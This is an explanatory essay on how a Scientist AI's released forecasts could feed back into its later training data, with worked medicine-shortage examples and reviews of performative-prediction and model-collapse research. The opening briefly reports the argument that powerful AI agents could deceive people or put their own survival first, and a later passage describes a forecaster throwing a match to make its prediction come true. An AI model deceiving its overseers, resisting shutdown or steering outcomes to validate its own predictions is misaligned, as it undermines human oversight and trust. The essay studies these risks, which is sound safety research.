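# Feedback of deployed predictions into a world model's later training data

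## What a Scientist AI is, and how a prediction can change its own outcome

A Scientist AI would model the world and estimate how probable statements are, but pursue no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to reach goals. They argued that powerful agents could come to deceive people or put their own survival first. In their view, a system that only explains its data would avoid much of that danger and could still help with research or act as a safety check on other AI.

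Bengio launched the organization LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build a Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article by Be Giant. LawZero is still building it, and so far only a design exists. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the most exact version of that design.

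People would ask such a system questions so they could act on the answers, and some of those actions would change the events the answers were about.

### The Predictor and its target

The central part of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

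Training pushes that number toward the posterior, the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from a prior and a fixed dataset. The prior gives each possible theory of the world a weight before any data come in. Shorter theories get more weight, and each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability. Bayes' rule then reweights the theories by how well each one fits the data. The target for a statement y in a context x is P₀(y | x, D), where P₀ is the prior and D is the dataset.

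The posterior averages over the theories that remain plausible. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and have equal priors, and one gives a medicine a 90% chance of running short next month while the other gives it 10%. The posterior probability of a shortage is then 50%. A network that used only one of the theories would return 90% or 10%, and would be overconfident either way.

A prior, a dataset and a question together determine one correct posterior, unless the question's premise is impossible. That posterior does not depend on what would happen if somebody heard it. It can still be wrong about the world if the data are limited or the prior is bad.

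Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for broad questions. Bengio and colleagues illustrated why in 2025 with the example of wet grass. The chance that rain wets the grass is easy to state, but finding the chance that it rained, given wet grass, requires weighing every other cause, such as snow or a sprinkler, in every combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially. The design therefore uses an approximate inference network, which does most of the computation once, during training, and then produces estimates quickly. More computing power should bring the estimates closer to the posterior, though some error remains with any finite amount.

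*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives some indirect evidence of how large such errors can be. It tested whether the probabilities given by seven leading language models were consistent with each other. A model's probability for an event should equal the average of its probabilities under each possible hidden cause, weighted by the probability it gives each cause. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Three other models had inconsistencies that persisted when the question was reworded, typically about seven to nine points near even odds. None of the seven had a Scientist AI's training, which penalizes this kind of mismatch, so a finished Predictor might do better, but strong general ability does not remove the problem by itself.

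### Claims, facts and the decision to release

Most available training data is text, which is full of claims that may be false. The design therefore includes a step called contextualization, which rewrites the training data to mark each record as either an observed fact or a claim made by a named source. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a web page on which the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. Contextualization turns this into a record that the society's FAQ made the claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim itself is. Whether the Earth accelerates upward becomes a separate question, and the Predictor should assign that idea a probability near zero because it fits badly with the rest of the data.

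Only direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven statements count as facts, and nearly everything else is treated as a claim. The 2026 paper lists what contextualization has to achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it.

A separate layer of code, the scaffold, calls the Predictor on users' behalf and decides which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate the probability of a designated harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer raises that probability by at least a set amount, the user gets a marker meaning "no prediction" instead. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds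 it.

A released answer is a probability that the system has given to users, rather than only computed. The distinction matters because people respond to the answers they receive.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative when releasing it changes the probability of the thing predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts a 1928 argument by the economist Oskar Morgenstern that any economic forecast published with authority would alter the economy it described. Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone.

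A prediction can make its own outcome more or less likely. If a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the platform displays the clip prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example of a self-defeating prediction, in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise.

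An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Each month a health agency asks how likely a certain medicine is to run short. When no forecast goes out, shortages occur in 60% of months; call this the no-release rate. When a forecast does go out, wholesalers read it and order extra stock, and the higher the number, the more they order. Say that releasing the answer q lowers the probability of a shortage by half of q:

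P(shortage if q is released) = 0.6 − 0.5q

If the agency publishes 0.6, which would have been accurate had nobody read it, the shortage probability drops to 0.3. If it publishes 0.3 instead, the wholesalers order less and the probability is 0.45. Only a forecast of 0.4 stays accurate once published, because the wholesalers' orders then lower the probability by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4.

An answer of this kind is self-consistent: it is still correct after its own effect on the outcome is counted. The general condition is

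q = P(outcome if q is released)

Bengio and colleagues want the answers that the scaffold releases to meet this condition, with the Predictor's own estimate on the right-hand side. Because the test relies on that estimate, an answer can pass and still be wrong if the Predictor misjudges how wholesalers behave.

### One solution, several or none

The condition need not have exactly one solution. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the prediction. On a graph of the resulting probability against the released one, both running from 0 to 1, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it because none is above 1. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the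 prediction comes true wherever it does.

Uniqueness requires more. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that it is sufficient for any change in the released number to change the outcome by a smaller amount. The wholesalers meet this condition because their response is half the size of the change in q.

Panic buying could make more than one forecast self-consistent. Suppose the probability of a medicine shortage is 20% if patients don't stockpile and 80% if they do, and that they stockpile whenever the forecast exceeds 50%. Forecasts of 20% and 80% would then both be correct once published. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, although the 80% forecast leaves many more patients without their medicine.

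*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a simple formula for self-fulfilling forecasts, such as inflation forecasts, which pull the outcome toward them. If q is the forecast probability and p is the probability without the forecast's influence, the resulting probability is αq + (1 − α)p, where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. When α is below 1, the forecast matches the resulting probability only if q = p. When α = 1, every forecast matches, so the forecaster in effect chooses the probability of the outcome.

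There may also be no solution. In a simplified version of the Covid-19 case by Boeken and colleagues, governments act exactly when the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and acting always works. Any forecast above one half then makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast matches the probability it produces. This requires a sudden jump in the response. Many wholesalers deciding separately will probably respond more smoothly, but a single official with a cut-off written into the rules may not.

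The 2026 design leaves these cases to the scaffold. Where several self-consistent answers exist, the scaffold picks among them by explicit, audited criteria, which may include a preference for the one with less predicted harm. Where none exists, it can release the answer that comes closest to being self-consistent. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, suggest breaking ties without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the answer that commits to least about the future. This is meant to avoid steering, whereas a preference for less predicted harm would openly steer toward 0.2 in the panic-buying case.

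Boeken and colleagues would instead have the forecaster predict the outcome for each possible response. A forecaster can say that infections will be few if governments act and many if they do not, and both statements are right whatever the governments decide. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it names, and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. In the medicine example, a forecast that named only the wholesalers' orders would fail if patients were stockpiling too.

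### Conditioning on an answer and setting it

The phrase "if q is released" can mean two things. Conditioning means taking the months in which the answer happened to be q and seeing how often a shortage followed. Intervening means setting the answer to q, whatever it would otherwise have been, and seeing whether a shortage follows. Writers on causality mark an intervention with "do", as in P(shortage | do(answer = q)). Potash describes the value in an intervention as imposed "rather than merely observed".

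The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose half of all months begin with trouble at a factory. Without a forecast, shortages follow in 90% of troubled months and 30% of calm ones, which averages to the earlier 60%. The wholesalers respond as they did above. A Predictor that has the factory news as context releases a forecast of 0.6 in troubled months and 0.2 in calm ones, and both forecasts are self-consistent (0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2).

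| Answer | Shortages in the months that had this answer | Shortages if every month had this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 30% |

In the middle column, high answers go with more shortages because factory trouble causes both. In the right-hand column, high answers lead to fewer shortages because they make wholesalers order more. Anyone who read the middle column as the effect of forecasting would wrongly conclude that high answers cause shortages.

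The 30% in the bottom row is an average over the two kinds of month, 0.6 in troubled months and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 in calm ones. Statisticians call this the back-door adjustment. It is valid here because the state of the factory is the only common cause of the answer and the shortage, and the answer does not affect the factory. But the records contain no calm month with an answer of 0.6, so the zero can't be counted from them and comes instead from the assumed behaviour of the wholesalers.

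Conditioning and intervening also differ in what they imply about the past. An observer who learns that the answer was 0.6 can be certain that the factory had trouble. If the answer is instead set to 0.6, the observer learns nothing about the factory, and the chance of trouble stays at one half. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to learn to treat released answers as interventions when it answers questions about them. They also require that these interventions never change the Predictor's estimates of the past, though they may change its estimates of the future.

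In another variant of the 2025 proposal, the question stipulates that the answer has no influence at all, for example because someone deletes it immediately. For the medicine, with the factory news left out, this variant gives 0.6, which is correct for a forecast nobody reads but wrong for a published one. All of these questions concern situations that mostly did not occur, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to them from a network "remains an open problem".

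The consequences of a Predictor's answers cannot feed back into the same training run, because the dataset is fixed before the run starts. The design also calls for consequence-invariant training, in which no signal favours a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. However, Bengio and colleagues allow later observations of those consequences into a larger dataset for a subsequent run, where they are treated as ordinary records. The 2025 proposal also describes a research cycle that adds new observations in every round. The first medicine Predictor would learn from months in which nobody had seen a forecast, while the second would learn partly from months in which wholesalers had read the first one's answers and ordered accordingly. This raises the question of what happens to a Predictor's answers when its training data contain the effects of earlier answers.

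## How released answers reach the next training set

A Scientist AI's protection against feedback covers one training run at a time. Bengio and colleagues consider only causal models in which a Predictor's answers could not have caused any of the records it was trained on. The answers could not have caused those records mainly because the Predictor did not exist when people collected them.

Consequence-invariant training adds to this protection. It forbids developers from choosing between saved versions of the network based on how accurate their forecasts were after release. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the match to be right. A Predictor in training cannot make its predictions come true this way, because the dataset was complete before the run began.

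Suppose developers gather more records and train a second Predictor on the old and new ones together. The rule about causes then applies to the second Predictor's answers, but not to the first Predictor's answers, which people were reading and acting on while the new records came in. The formal test for consequence-invariant training swaps futures that are equally probable under the prior and requires the training process to behave the same way after the swap. It doesn't cover events that happened before the second training run, including the first Predictor's answers and any shortage they helped cause.

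The design treats records of such shortages like any others, so a developer may add last month's shortages to the dataset. But the developer would break the design's rules by keeping a network architecture because its released forecasts came true.

The target of the first run is P₀(y | x, D₁), and the target of the second is P₀(y | x, D₂). D₂ contains all of D₁, which describes a world without the Predictor's forecasts, along with data from a world in which people read them. An exact posterior would account for the possibility that forecasts had changed outcomes, provided the records showed which forecasts were released and when, but the rules for a single run do not require the records to include that information.

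### A static dataset and a repeating cycle

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described the training environment as a static dataset that "has no feedback loop with the outside world". But the research cycle in the same paper depends on such a loop. The system proposes experiments to tell its theories apart, people carry them out, and the results go into the dataset.

The two descriptions are compatible because one covers a run, during which nothing comes in from outside, and the other covers the time between runs, when a great deal does. The 2025 paper cautions against a faster version of the cycle, in which the system's outputs and new observations are fed into its next query, because this would be a way to turn the system into an agent. A retrained Predictor still keeps no memory from one query to the next, but its weights can carry the effects of old answers from one run to the next.

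No published experiment appears to have tested this loop on anything like a Scientist AI. The 2026 paper suggests creating toy cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the training data, so that the network can learn what releasing an answer does. Its proposed future work includes testing contextualization and better approximating the posterior, but not repeated retraining. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 was instead about whether language models can detect artificial disturbances to their own internal activity. Potash's October experiment was motivated by the Scientist AI, but it tested existing models once, without retraining any of them.

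The case for taking the loop seriously therefore rests on reasoning about the design and on what researchers know about other predictive systems. Answers can reach the next dataset in at least four ways.

### Answers change actions, and actions change outcomes

A second region makes the medicine example more troublesome. In the first one, wholesalers responded to a high forecast by ordering more, which made shortages rarer. In region B it is the pharmacies that respond, by stocking up from a limited supply. Each pharmacy that fills its back room leaves less for the others, so a higher forecast makes a shortage more likely:

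P(shortage if q is released) = 0.10 + 0.60q

The probability is 0.15 when no forecast is published, but would be 0.10 if the published forecast were zero. Pharmacies that receive no forecast keep a little extra stock, and a forecast of zero would reassure them that they don't need to.

The first Predictor learns from months without forecasts and estimates the probability of a shortage at 0.15. Before releasing that number, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate whether it would still be right once published. Suppose the Predictor, which has never seen a forecast released in region B, expects publication to have no effect. Then 0.15 passes the check. The health agency publishes it, the pharmacies order somewhat more than before, and the probability of a shortage becomes 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19.

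Shortages now occur in 19% of months, and the new dataset records each one correctly. Each record gives the region, the month and whether the medicine was in stock, but by default it omits the forecast. A second Predictor that relied on the recent months would estimate the risk in region B at 0.19. One that pooled equal numbers of old and new months would estimate it at 0.17, which was not the true rate in either period. If the agency then published 0.19, the true rate would rise again, to 0.214.

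The change in region B would be hard to notice. Over five years, a 15% rate produces nine shortages on average and a 19% rate about eleven, but chance alone often moves a five-year count by three in either direction.

There would also be other explanations, such as a run of bad flu seasons. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, separates changes in data that come from outside a model from changes caused by the model's use. The two kinds of change can look the same in a table of outcomes. An ageing population changes a hospital's data whatever software the hospital runs, while a successful programme of follow-up visits for patients whom a model has marked as high-risk changes the data because of the model.

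The review uses Pagan and colleagues' classification of feedback loops, which includes the outcome feedback loop, where a decision changes the outcome that later training tries to predict. For example, a model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. In medicine, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. In both cases, a later model would train on an accurate record that seems to confirm the earlier prediction.

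A forecast can also change the inputs to later predictions, which is a separate loop in the same classification. Pharmacy stock levels would be an obvious context for the second Predictor, and the first forecast has already changed them in region B.

Bengio and colleagues assume that causal mechanisms stay the same over time, so the same ones govern similar past and future events. Region B can satisfy this assumption, because its pharmacies would also have stocked up in earlier years if anyone had published a forecast. But the shortage rate can still change as soon as forecasts begin, and a Predictor trained only on data from before then may learn the old rate as if it were the mechanism.

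### Answers become text

People also repeat a forecasting system's answers. A newspaper prints a forecast, a trade association cites the newspaper, and a later web crawl collects both. Contextualization would mark these sentences as claims.

The claims still count as evidence. When a record reports that somebody asserted a statement, Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider the statement's truth as one possible explanation of the record. This requirement is supposed to let a Predictor learn from human testimony, but the learning can go wrong when the testimony originally came from an earlier Predictor.

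Suppose the first Predictor gives a 70% probability that a medicine causes a certain rash, and three news outlets then report that the link is likely. The second Predictor treats the reports as independent evidence, each twice as likely to appear if the link is real. This raises the odds from 7:3 to 56:3, and the probability from 70% to 95%. But the outlets were repeating the first answer and would have done so whether or not the link was real, so their reports add no evidence and the probability should have stayed at 70%.

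Unlike the shortage in region B, the rash does not depend on the forecast, and only the written record has changed. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related loop, identified by Khritankov, in which a model's predictions are used as inputs to later predictions. They add that its effects may become visible only after the model has been in use for some time.

Evidence from current language models is mixed on how well a network would weigh such reports. Some of Potash's test questions asked about a claim with several linked parts and gave reports on those parts from sources of varying reliability. When the questions described that reliability only in words, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave direct answers that differed from the answers implied by their other judgments by an average of 0.64 and 0.80 in log-odds. Near even odds, those gaps amount to about 15 and 19 percentage points. On synthetic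 questions that supplied every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The test included no sources quoting an AI, so it shows only that some models have trouble weighing testimony even without that complication. Recording where each claim came from could help if the record went back to the original answer.

### Answers decide what gets measured

A forecast can affect the next dataset by influencing which cases people observe, even if it changes neither the outcome nor the surrounding text. A bank that lends only to applicants its model rates as likely to repay never finds out whether the others would have repaid. Pagan and colleagues call this a model feedback loop. In a related sampling loop, some groups supply less data each round and may eventually disappear from the dataset. Police forecasts raise the same concern because patrols record more crime in the places they visit.

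The effect can hide what a forecast has done. Suppose the health agency used to inspect medicine stocks everywhere, but now sends inspectors only where the forecast is above 30%. Without an inspection, half of all shortages go unreported. Region B has a forecast of 15%, so it gets no inspectors. The forecast has caused shortages there to rise to 19% of months, but the records show them in only 9.5%. Training on these records would lower the second Predictor's estimate of the risk in region B.

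The research cycle of 2025 deliberately chooses what to measure. To train the part that proposes experiments, the system samples a candidate experiment, then a relevant theory, then a result that the theory predicts. From many simulated cases, it learns to estimate how much each real experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and it favours the ones that would reduce it most. This is a sensible way to do science, but it means that new observations cluster where the current theories disagree, and an error they all share may go untested.

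The formal framework of 2026 partly accounts for selection. It represents both the content of each record and the choice of which statement to observe, so the posterior can take into account that somebody made this measurement and not another. But Bengio and colleagues treat those choices as causally exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the model causes them. This assumption is reasonable for a dataset assembled before any Predictor existed, but it fits the second dataset badly if the first Predictor's answers determined where the inspectors went. They also leave deliberate manipulation of data selection outside their analysis, but that exclusion does not cover the agency in this example, which is only trying to save money on inspections.

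### Answers change the next questions

The answers people read affect what they ask next. If a 15% forecast for region B reassures hospital buyers, they may spend the next year asking about a third region, where the forecast is 40%.

Those questions can affect training without adding any facts about medicines. In the 2026 design, the training loss is an average over many queries, and developers must decide how often each kind of query appears. The design requires a minimum share for safety queries and rules out mixes that favour some equally probable futures over others, but otherwise leaves the choice largely open. With unlimited computing power, the mix would make no difference, because the same posterior is the best answer to every query in it. With limited computing power, the network becomes more accurate on the queries it is trained on most. If developers based the mix on what users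 had recently asked, the network would get little training on region B just when that region's shortage rate had changed.

The accuracy argument in the 2026 paper also depends on the assumption that, with enough training, large errors become rare among the questions users ask. An error on a question that almost nobody asks hardly affects accuracy measured this way. If an early answer discourages follow-up questions, a mistake in it can therefore last a long time while overall accuracy looks good.

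Users may also change what they tell the system. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms, knowing that people marked as high-risk receive extra care after discharge. Pharmacies would have a similar reason to understate their stocks if they expected a high forecast to bring them priority deliveries. Their reports could then enter the next dataset as claims, and contextualization would correctly record who made them.

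This route is the most speculative, because it depends on how developers use query logs and user reports. It is also the easiest to close, since developers can set the mix of training queries without looking at the logs.

### Model collapse and data feedback loops

This loop resembles two better-known problems, model collapse and bias amplification through retraining. In both, a model's own outputs serve as the training data, whereas the second Predictor in region B trains on shortages that really happened.

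In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text, but the damage was minor when they kept a tenth of it. In one chain, a passage about medieval buildings had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the ninth generation.

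When a model is trained on an earlier model's output, rare cases disappear first, largely because of sampling. An event with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand generated examples. If it is missing, the next model has no examples of it to learn from. Each generation also adds its own errors to those it learned from the previous one.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that earlier experiments on model collapse had mostly discarded old data. In the linear model it analysed, error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each synthetic dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value if the datasets accumulate alongside the real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data, 1%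 or less in some settings, can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The two results are compatible, since error can stop growing without falling to the level that real data alone would allow.

Research on bias amplification first studied a single round of training. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model on labelled photographs. Men did the cooking in 33% of the training pictures that showed cooking, but the trained model put men in that role in only 16% of cases. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied what happens when model-produced labels like these enter later training sets.

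They let each round add m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. Say the model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most δ. The bias of the growing dataset then settles where the human labels pull it down as hard as the model's labels push it up, at most kδ/m above its original level. The model adds another δ of its own, which makes the total amplification at most

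δ(m + k)/m

With four model labels for every human one, a bias of one percentage point per round can grow to at most five points. Taori and Hashimoto found that models are most stable when their outputs resemble random draws from the training data. A model that always picks the most likely label turns a 67% majority into 100%, while one that draws labels in proportion to their probability leaves it unchanged.

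A Predictor trained to give accurate probabilities should do well by that standard, with a δ close to zero. A low δ would not help in region B, because a published forecast can change whether a medicine runs out, whereas labelling a photograph does not change who was cooking in it. The first forecast of 0.15 matched the data perfectly, and releasing it still moved the shortage rate to 0.19.

The remedies for model collapse do not solve this problem either. Keeping the old data limits model collapse, and the Scientist AI design does this because each new dataset contains the previous one. In region B, however, this only moves the estimate from 0.19 back to 0.17. Filtering out machine-written text would remove some of the news reports about the rash, but not the shortage records, which contain no machine-written text.

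## What an approximate network learns from outcomes its answers helped cause

The second Predictor's records correctly show which months had shortages, but not why they happened. If a forecast of 25% goes out every month and shortages follow in 25% of months, the forecast may have described the region well. Or pharmacies may have read it and stocked up, causing enough shortages to make it accurate. Both explanations imply the same shortage rate until somebody changes the forecast or stops publishing it.

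### Three rules that fit the same records

Region B follows 0.10 + 0.60q, as before. Suppose that a neighbouring region, A, has pharmacies that respond to forecasts in the same way but a more reliable supply:

P(shortage if q is released) = 0.04 + 0.60q

After enough rounds of retraining, the forecasts settle at 0.10 in region A and 0.25 in region B. From then on, outcomes match forecasts in both regions, since 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 and 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25.

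A network could fit these records with a region-only rule, under which the risk is 10% in A and 25% in B regardless of the published forecast. It could also fit them with an echo rule, under which the risk equals the published forecast. Both rules are false, but they fit the settled months exactly as well as the true rule does.

| Forecast | Region-only rule | Echo rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
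| A, 0.10 published | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B, 0.25 published | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A, 0.25 published | 10% | 25% | 19% |
| B, 0.10 published | 25% | 10% | 16% |
| A, nothing published | 10% | undefined | 9% |
| B, nothing published | 25% | undefined | 15% |

The last two entries in the right-hand column include the extra stock that pharmacies keep when they hear no forecast, which adds five points to the risk under a forecast of zero.

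More months of the same kind would not help. Let s be the settled forecast for a region, and let b be the strength of the forecast's effect. Every rule of the form

P(shortage if q is released) = s + b(q − s)

gives the same probability when q = s, because the second term disappears. The region-only rule has b = 0, the echo rule has b = 1, and the true rule has b = 0.6. A negative b, which would mean that forecasts prevent shortages, fits too. A million settled months would therefore not reveal even whether publishing forecasts makes shortages more or less common.

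### An exact reasoner and a trained network

An exact Bayesian reasoner would keep all of these rules and weight them by their priors and any other evidence it had. It would predict 25% for region B under the usual forecast, because the rules agree there. The rules disagree about what would happen if the agency published 0.10 instead, so it would average their predictions using those weights. If the three rules in the table had equal weights, the average would be 17%.

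The reasoner could also use the months before the forecasts settled. When the agency first published a forecast of 0.15 in region B, shortages rose to 19% of months. Under either the echo rule or a region-only rule fitted to the earlier records, they would have stayed at 15%. But five years of such months would on average multiply the odds in favour of the true rule by only about 1.4. Data from a hundred medicines with the same pattern and independent shortages would be decisive. Until it had enough evidence, the reasoner would remain openly undecided.

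A trained network may end up with one rule instead of leaving b undecided in this way. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, but every value of b produces the same errors on the settled records. The rule it learns must therefore depend on something else, such as its starting weights, architecture or other training data.

If newspapers printed the forecasts and the text is part of the input, the echo rule can predict the outcome for every region and every medicine just by copying the printed number, whereas the region-only rule needs a separate stored number for each. An exact reasoner that prefers short theories would also have to explain where the forecasts came from, which would make the echo rule's theory longer and remove much of this advantage. A network whose training questions mostly supply the forecast and ask for the outcome can learn the echo rule without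 explaining the forecasts.

The Scientist AI design tries to prevent this by making the posterior the only target with zero loss. A network that matched the exact reasoner on every question, including questions about changed forecasts, would give the echo rule and the region-only rule the right probabilities. However, nobody can compute those probabilities to check. The penalty for inconsistent probabilities doesn't ensure that they are right, because a network can follow either rule with perfect consistency.

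Networks can learn more than the crudest approximation. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) examined transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that predicted sequences involving two interacting agents. The transformers represented the beliefs about each agent separately. Replacing these representations with ones from a different sequence moved the predictions about 98% of the way to those that suited the replacement, so the networks were using them. A Predictor might similarly represent the pharmacies' supply separately from their response to forecasts. That would make the true rule learnable, but the settled records would still provide no information about how strong the response is.

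### The dependence returns when someone asks a question

A user who asks about next month's risk in region B doesn't supply the forecast, because the forecast is what the user wants. A network that has learned that outcomes depend on forecasts must therefore fill in the missing number by estimating what the system is likely to say:

P(shortage) = sum over q of P(the system releases q) × P(shortage if q is released)

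This step also occurs in a well-trained network. In the 2026 design, released answers are variables in the same world model as the weather and the shortages. Bengio and colleagues define the posterior over all these variables, so even an exact answer to a plain question about region B depends on what the system may publish. The approximate network adds two possible errors, one in its estimate of the answer and one in the rule that links the answer to the outcome.

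Suppose that a new factory improves region B's supply until the region follows region A's rule, 0.04 + 0.60q. A network that had learned the true rule and was given news of the factory could compute that the self-consistent forecast is now 0.10. For a network that had learned the echo rule, the news would matter only as evidence about its own next answer. If past records still led it to predict that this answer would be 0.25, it would return 0.25. The agency would publish that forecast, pharmacies would stock up as usual, and shortages would occur in 19% of months, rather than the 10% that would follow a forecast of 0.10.

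The scaffold's self-consistency check would not catch the mistake, because every candidate answer passes under the echo rule. If the scaffold then chose the candidate with the least predicted harm, it would publish a forecast close to zero. With region B's original supply, shortages would then occur in about 10% of months. That is far better than 25%, but the published forecast would be badly wrong.

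### Can a network predict its own answers?

How far this can go depends partly on whether a network can estimate its own output. *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), tested this by asking language models about properties of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the next number they gave would be even. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning first. Without special training, they did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. After each model was trained on examples of its own behaviour, accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o and from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B.

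Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama still predicted its own behaviour better, by 17 percentage points. The researchers suggested that a model might run the hypothetical prompt internally and read off the property they had asked about, though they did not test this. The ability failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

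*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), a later and broader test, had much less favourable results. It compared how often models showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure with the models' predictions about themselves, across nine evaluations and 12 model configurations from six laboratories. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.28. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies.

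The 2024 experiment dealt with short outputs, and the other study dealt with a rate of misconduct across many conversations. A Predictor's answer is a single number, so it is closer to the short outputs. No model in either study was asked to predict a probability it would publish, so neither study measured how accurately a Predictor would estimate its own answer.

Poor self-knowledge would offer little protection. Blandfort and Pawar gave two models the same record of one model's past behaviour, and the other model predicted that behaviour better (a correlation of 0.28) than the model itself did (0.19). A Predictor could likewise estimate its next answer from its predecessors' published answers. This would be trivial in region B, where the forecast has been 0.25 every month.

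The estimate would be less reliable after a change. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record could improve its narrow self-predictions but also changed its behaviour, so those predictions partly described the model as it was before the training. The second Predictor would have the same problem if it inferred its own answers from the first Predictor's answers.

### Taking one's own answer as evidence

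A network may also treat its own output as information about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not on what the expert knew, correctly learns that the opened box always has the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats the pick as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain of winning, although its real chance is one half.

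The earlier example, in which the published forecasts were 0.6 in months of factory trouble and 0.2 in calm ones, has the same structure. Suppose that a new network trains on those records but no longer receives the factory news. If it evaluates 0.6 as a possible forecast and treats that number as evidence of trouble, it will predict shortages in 60% of months, so 0.6 will appear self-consistent. The same reasoning would make 0.2 appear self-consistent. But a number chosen without the news is not evidence about the factory, and shortages would actually occur in 30% of months if the network published 0.6 and in 50% if it published 0.2. The right forecast without the news is 0.4, which never appears in the records.

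Ortega and colleagues showed that the error disappears if the model treats its choice as an intervention. Picking a box then leaves the chance that it holds the prize at one half. They also showed that this remedy requires knowing the causal structure. If somebody waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, certainty that the prize was there would be correct. The network in the pharmacy example lacks the causal information it would need, which is whether the forecast followed the risk or the risk followed the forecast.

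*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that doesn't know who wrote a paper. The model guesses "Maxwell", then treats the name in its own output as evidence that Maxwell wrote it. More data from the same source would not fix this, because the people who wrote the training text often knew things they didn't write down.

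Retraining on the model's own actions can correct this, however. Douglas and colleagues proved this for a fixed environment and demonstrated it with small models playing simple games. In the factory example, the equivalent would be to add records of months when an uninformed Predictor published 0.6 and shortages followed only 30% of the time. Those records would correct the false association between the forecast and trouble at the factory.

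This is a point in favour of retraining on consequences, and it suggests that feedback does more than spoil the data. But retraining fixes the problem only if the model has tried actions that did not follow the hidden information. In the settled regions, each region always gets the same forecast, so another year of records would contain no such trial. Retraining can also go further than a Scientist AI's designers would want, because the models in the proof were choosing actions to obtain a reward and, in the limit, retraining made them optimal at obtaining it.

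### Questions about a world without the answer

A user can specify in the question that nobody will act on the answer. The correct answer for region B is then 15%. But if the agency has published a forecast every month for years, the only records from months without a forecast are old.

Shortages occurred in 15% of months before forecasts began and in 25% after the forecasts settled. The records also can't show whether the forecasts or growing demand caused the increase. To answer the stipulated question for next month, the network has to combine a recent date with the absence of a forecast, and the records contain no example of that combination.

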